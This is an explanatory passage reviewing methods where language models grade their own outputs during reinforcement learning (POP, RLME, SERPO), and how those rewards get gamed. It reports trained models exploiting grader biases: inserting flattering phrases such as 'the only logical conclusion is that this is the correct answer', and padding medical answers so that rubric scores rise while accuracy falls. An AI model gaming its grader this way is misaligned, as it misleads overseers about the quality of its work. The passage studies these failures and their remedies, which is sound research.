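POP uses no stronger models. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) have Qwen2.5-7B read a document and write a question with a reference answer. The model answers the question up to 32 times without the document, then uses the document to write a rubric of at most five criteria. If a criterion has a definite answer, the model copies it from the text. For the lighthouse, one criterion might be "reason for the choice of stone", with the answer "the local sandstone crumbled in salt air". The model marks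 its responses with this rubric and trains with DPO to prefer the best response to the worst. POP leaves out pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, so that the model doesn't simply learn to write more.

The gains were modest. The base model's score rose from 26.7 to 29.6 on 500 HealthBench questions, compared with 27.5 after ordinary training on the same text. Its win rate against GPT-4 on ArenaHard, a set of varied requests, rose from 12.3% to 16.2%. The version already trained to follow instructions gained less than one point on HealthBench. GPT-4.1-mini graded these tests but was not used in the training.

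### Grading without a reference or a document

The simplest reward comes from asking a model whether the response is right. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, call their method RLME and use

reward = log P("Yes" | problem, response, "Is the answer correct?")

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and 0.5 gives −0.69. When Qwen3-4B-Base graded its own answers, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when it was trained with the true answers. Some of this gain may come from learning to put the answer in the required box, since format rewards alone produced large gains in the earlier self-questioning experiments.

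SERPO is a more elaborate system for open-ended questions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, give a model the questions from a benchmark but not the rubrics. Frozen copies of the model write the criteria and do the marking:

1. One frozen copy writes a first set of criteria for each question.
2. The model being trained writes eight responses. Another frozen copy gives the probability that each response meets each criterion.
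3. A program stores a good, a middling and a bad response, chosen to be as far apart in score as possible.
4. From time to time, a frozen copy compares the stored responses and proposes criteria that would explain the differences.
5. The program drops criteria that repeatedly fail to separate the stored responses in the right order.

The usefulness of a criterion is

usefulness = 4 × variance of its scores × agreement with the order good, middling, bad

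If every stored response gets 0.95 for "recommends seeing a doctor", the variance is zero and the criterion is eventually removed. If the good, middling and bad responses get 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the criterion's usefulness is 0.43. The reward is the average of the criterion scores, weighted by usefulness.

This is somewhat circular, because which responses count as good depends on the model's earlier criteria. If those criteria favour confident but wrong advice, new criteria that also favour it will look useful.

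GPT-5.1 marked the results with the benchmarks' official rubrics. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 32.3 to 49.8 on HealthBench and from 57.3 to 77.6 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. A version trained with the official rubrics and a stronger grader reached 56.1 and 82.7. Much of the gain was possible without evolving rubrics. Rewarding responses for covering claims that at least half of the group made, a kind of majority vote, raised the scores to 43.7 and 69.4. These scores are on the questions used in training. On four other benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 0.8 to 6.1 points.

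*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model compare its own responses in pairs and rewards each response by its share of wins. The model also gets a reward for verdicts that match the overall ranking. This raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4% to 59.9%. But the verdicts can agree with each other and still be wrong, as can the answers in a majority vote.

The systems differ in where the grader's information comes from and in who does the grading:

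| System | What the grader has | Grader during training |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook self-learning | A human-written solution | A stronger model |
| ARES and Autodata | A rubric from a stronger model | A stronger model |
| AI co-scientists | A rubric from other models | A frozen copy |
| POP | A rubric the model wrote with the document in view | The model itself |
| SERPO | A rubric the model wrote from its own responses | A frozen copy |
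| RLME | Only the question and response | The model itself or a frozen copy |

Of these systems, only POP gets its whole reward from unlabelled text and the model being trained. It also has some of the smallest gains, although the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Is judging easier than answering?

Self-grading relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce. A proof may take an unusual idea to find, but it can be checked one step at a time. As with self-written quizzes, the grader can also have information that the copy answering the question lacks. If the rubric includes "the local sandstone crumbled in salt air", the grader only has to recognise a paraphrase.

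Neither advantage exists when RLME's evaluator has to judge an answer about the lighthouse stone without the passage. The gap is also small for omissions, because an evaluator has to know about a dangerous drug interaction to notice that medical advice leaves it out. Some flaws in a research plan appear only when somebody carries it out.

Even with a rubric, some graders make many mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with the majority verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical questions, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 62%. Measured against the panel, Qwen wrongly gave credit on 37% of all criteria and wrongly refused it on 1%.

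Goel and colleagues graded research plans with a model of the same family and size as the one being trained, but experts still preferred the results. Requiring the grader to list faults instead of just approving a plan may have offset its tendency to mark too high.

### When only the grader's score improves

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a simple way to think about a grader's mistakes. This 2026 paper treats the score as a sum:

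grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose a grader is biased toward long answers. One response has a quality of 0.6 and gains 0.1 from the bias, while another has a quality of 0.5 and gains 0.3. The worse response scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7, so training makes such responses more common. Early in training, quality and score usually rise together because there are many real faults to fix. Later, exploiting the bias may be the only easy way left to raise the score.

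Mahmoud and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly judged the model to satisfy, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

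Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for claims the response never made, or for being on the right topic without making the required point. For example, "Sandstone is a soft rock" might get credit for the point about salt air.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that an independent grader's scores actually fell during training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent check. On the harder part of HealthBench, the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, Claude's score dropped about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. If GPT-4o-mini were merely generous, it would have given higher marks throughout, but its score wouldn't have kept rising as Claude's fell.

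RLME also collapsed when Rentschler and Roberts kept training. Accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made the evaluator more likely to agree.

A better grader isn't enough if the rubric is flawed. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the responses of the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b to those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

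The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a response for including something. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but would find it nearly impossible to list every way it could mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) similarly reports that in medical consultations, rubric coverage rose by five points while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28.

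This casts some doubt on SERPO's large gains, since HealthBench's own rubrics also mostly reward inclusion (76% of the weight, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count). SERPO's responses were 38% longer than the original model's, so a comparison without rubrics would be useful. Penalties aren't an easy fix. When Kulikov and colleagues let a program revise Autodata's instructions, it dropped criteria with negative weights because they often wrongly penalized good answers.

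### Remedies

Averaging several reviews reduces noise, but not a bias that the reviews share. Different models might have different biases, and Rentschler and Roberts tried a panel of four evaluators, including the model being trained. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that raised most of the evaluators' scores.

Freezing the grader at least stops it from changing along with the model it grades. In SERPO, training the grader instead of freezing it cut the HealthBench score from 49.8 to 43.2. But freezing made little difference in RLME's shorter runs. The graders that Mahmoud's and Yang's groups used never changed during training, so a fixed grader can still be exploited.

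Yang and colleagues drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step, so that no single trick always raises the reward. In science, dropping half of them raised Claude's average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak. Without dropout, the model peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training at that point would have helped more.

Deciding when to stop training requires an independent measure. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every reward. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric to the probability it assigns with it. In all four of their main runs, this relative probability peaked within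 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) tells the grader to quote the text that satisfies each content criterion, to avoid rewarding responses that merely claim to be correct. When the researchers regraded finished responses with this instruction, the average score fell. The instruction should also work for training rewards, though quoting a claim doesn't prove it true.

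In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, the most effective remedy was to show the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the problems. With answers to 1% of them, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10% it stayed stable. So few answers may be enough partly because the reward is a logarithm. If an evaluator that has been shown the answer gives a wrong response a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9, which outweighs many small gains from flattery. A few hundred human answers could therefore protect a much larger amount of self-graded training, at least in school maths.

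In textbook self-learning, people wrote the questions and reference answers, and a stronger model checks the proofs. In ARES and Autodata, stronger models write questions and rubrics from documents and grade the responses, whereas in POP the model being trained does all of this itself. RLME and SERPO use existing questions and have the model grade its own responses, so their rewards don't draw on documents. RLME also needs a few ground-truth answers to remain stable in long runs.
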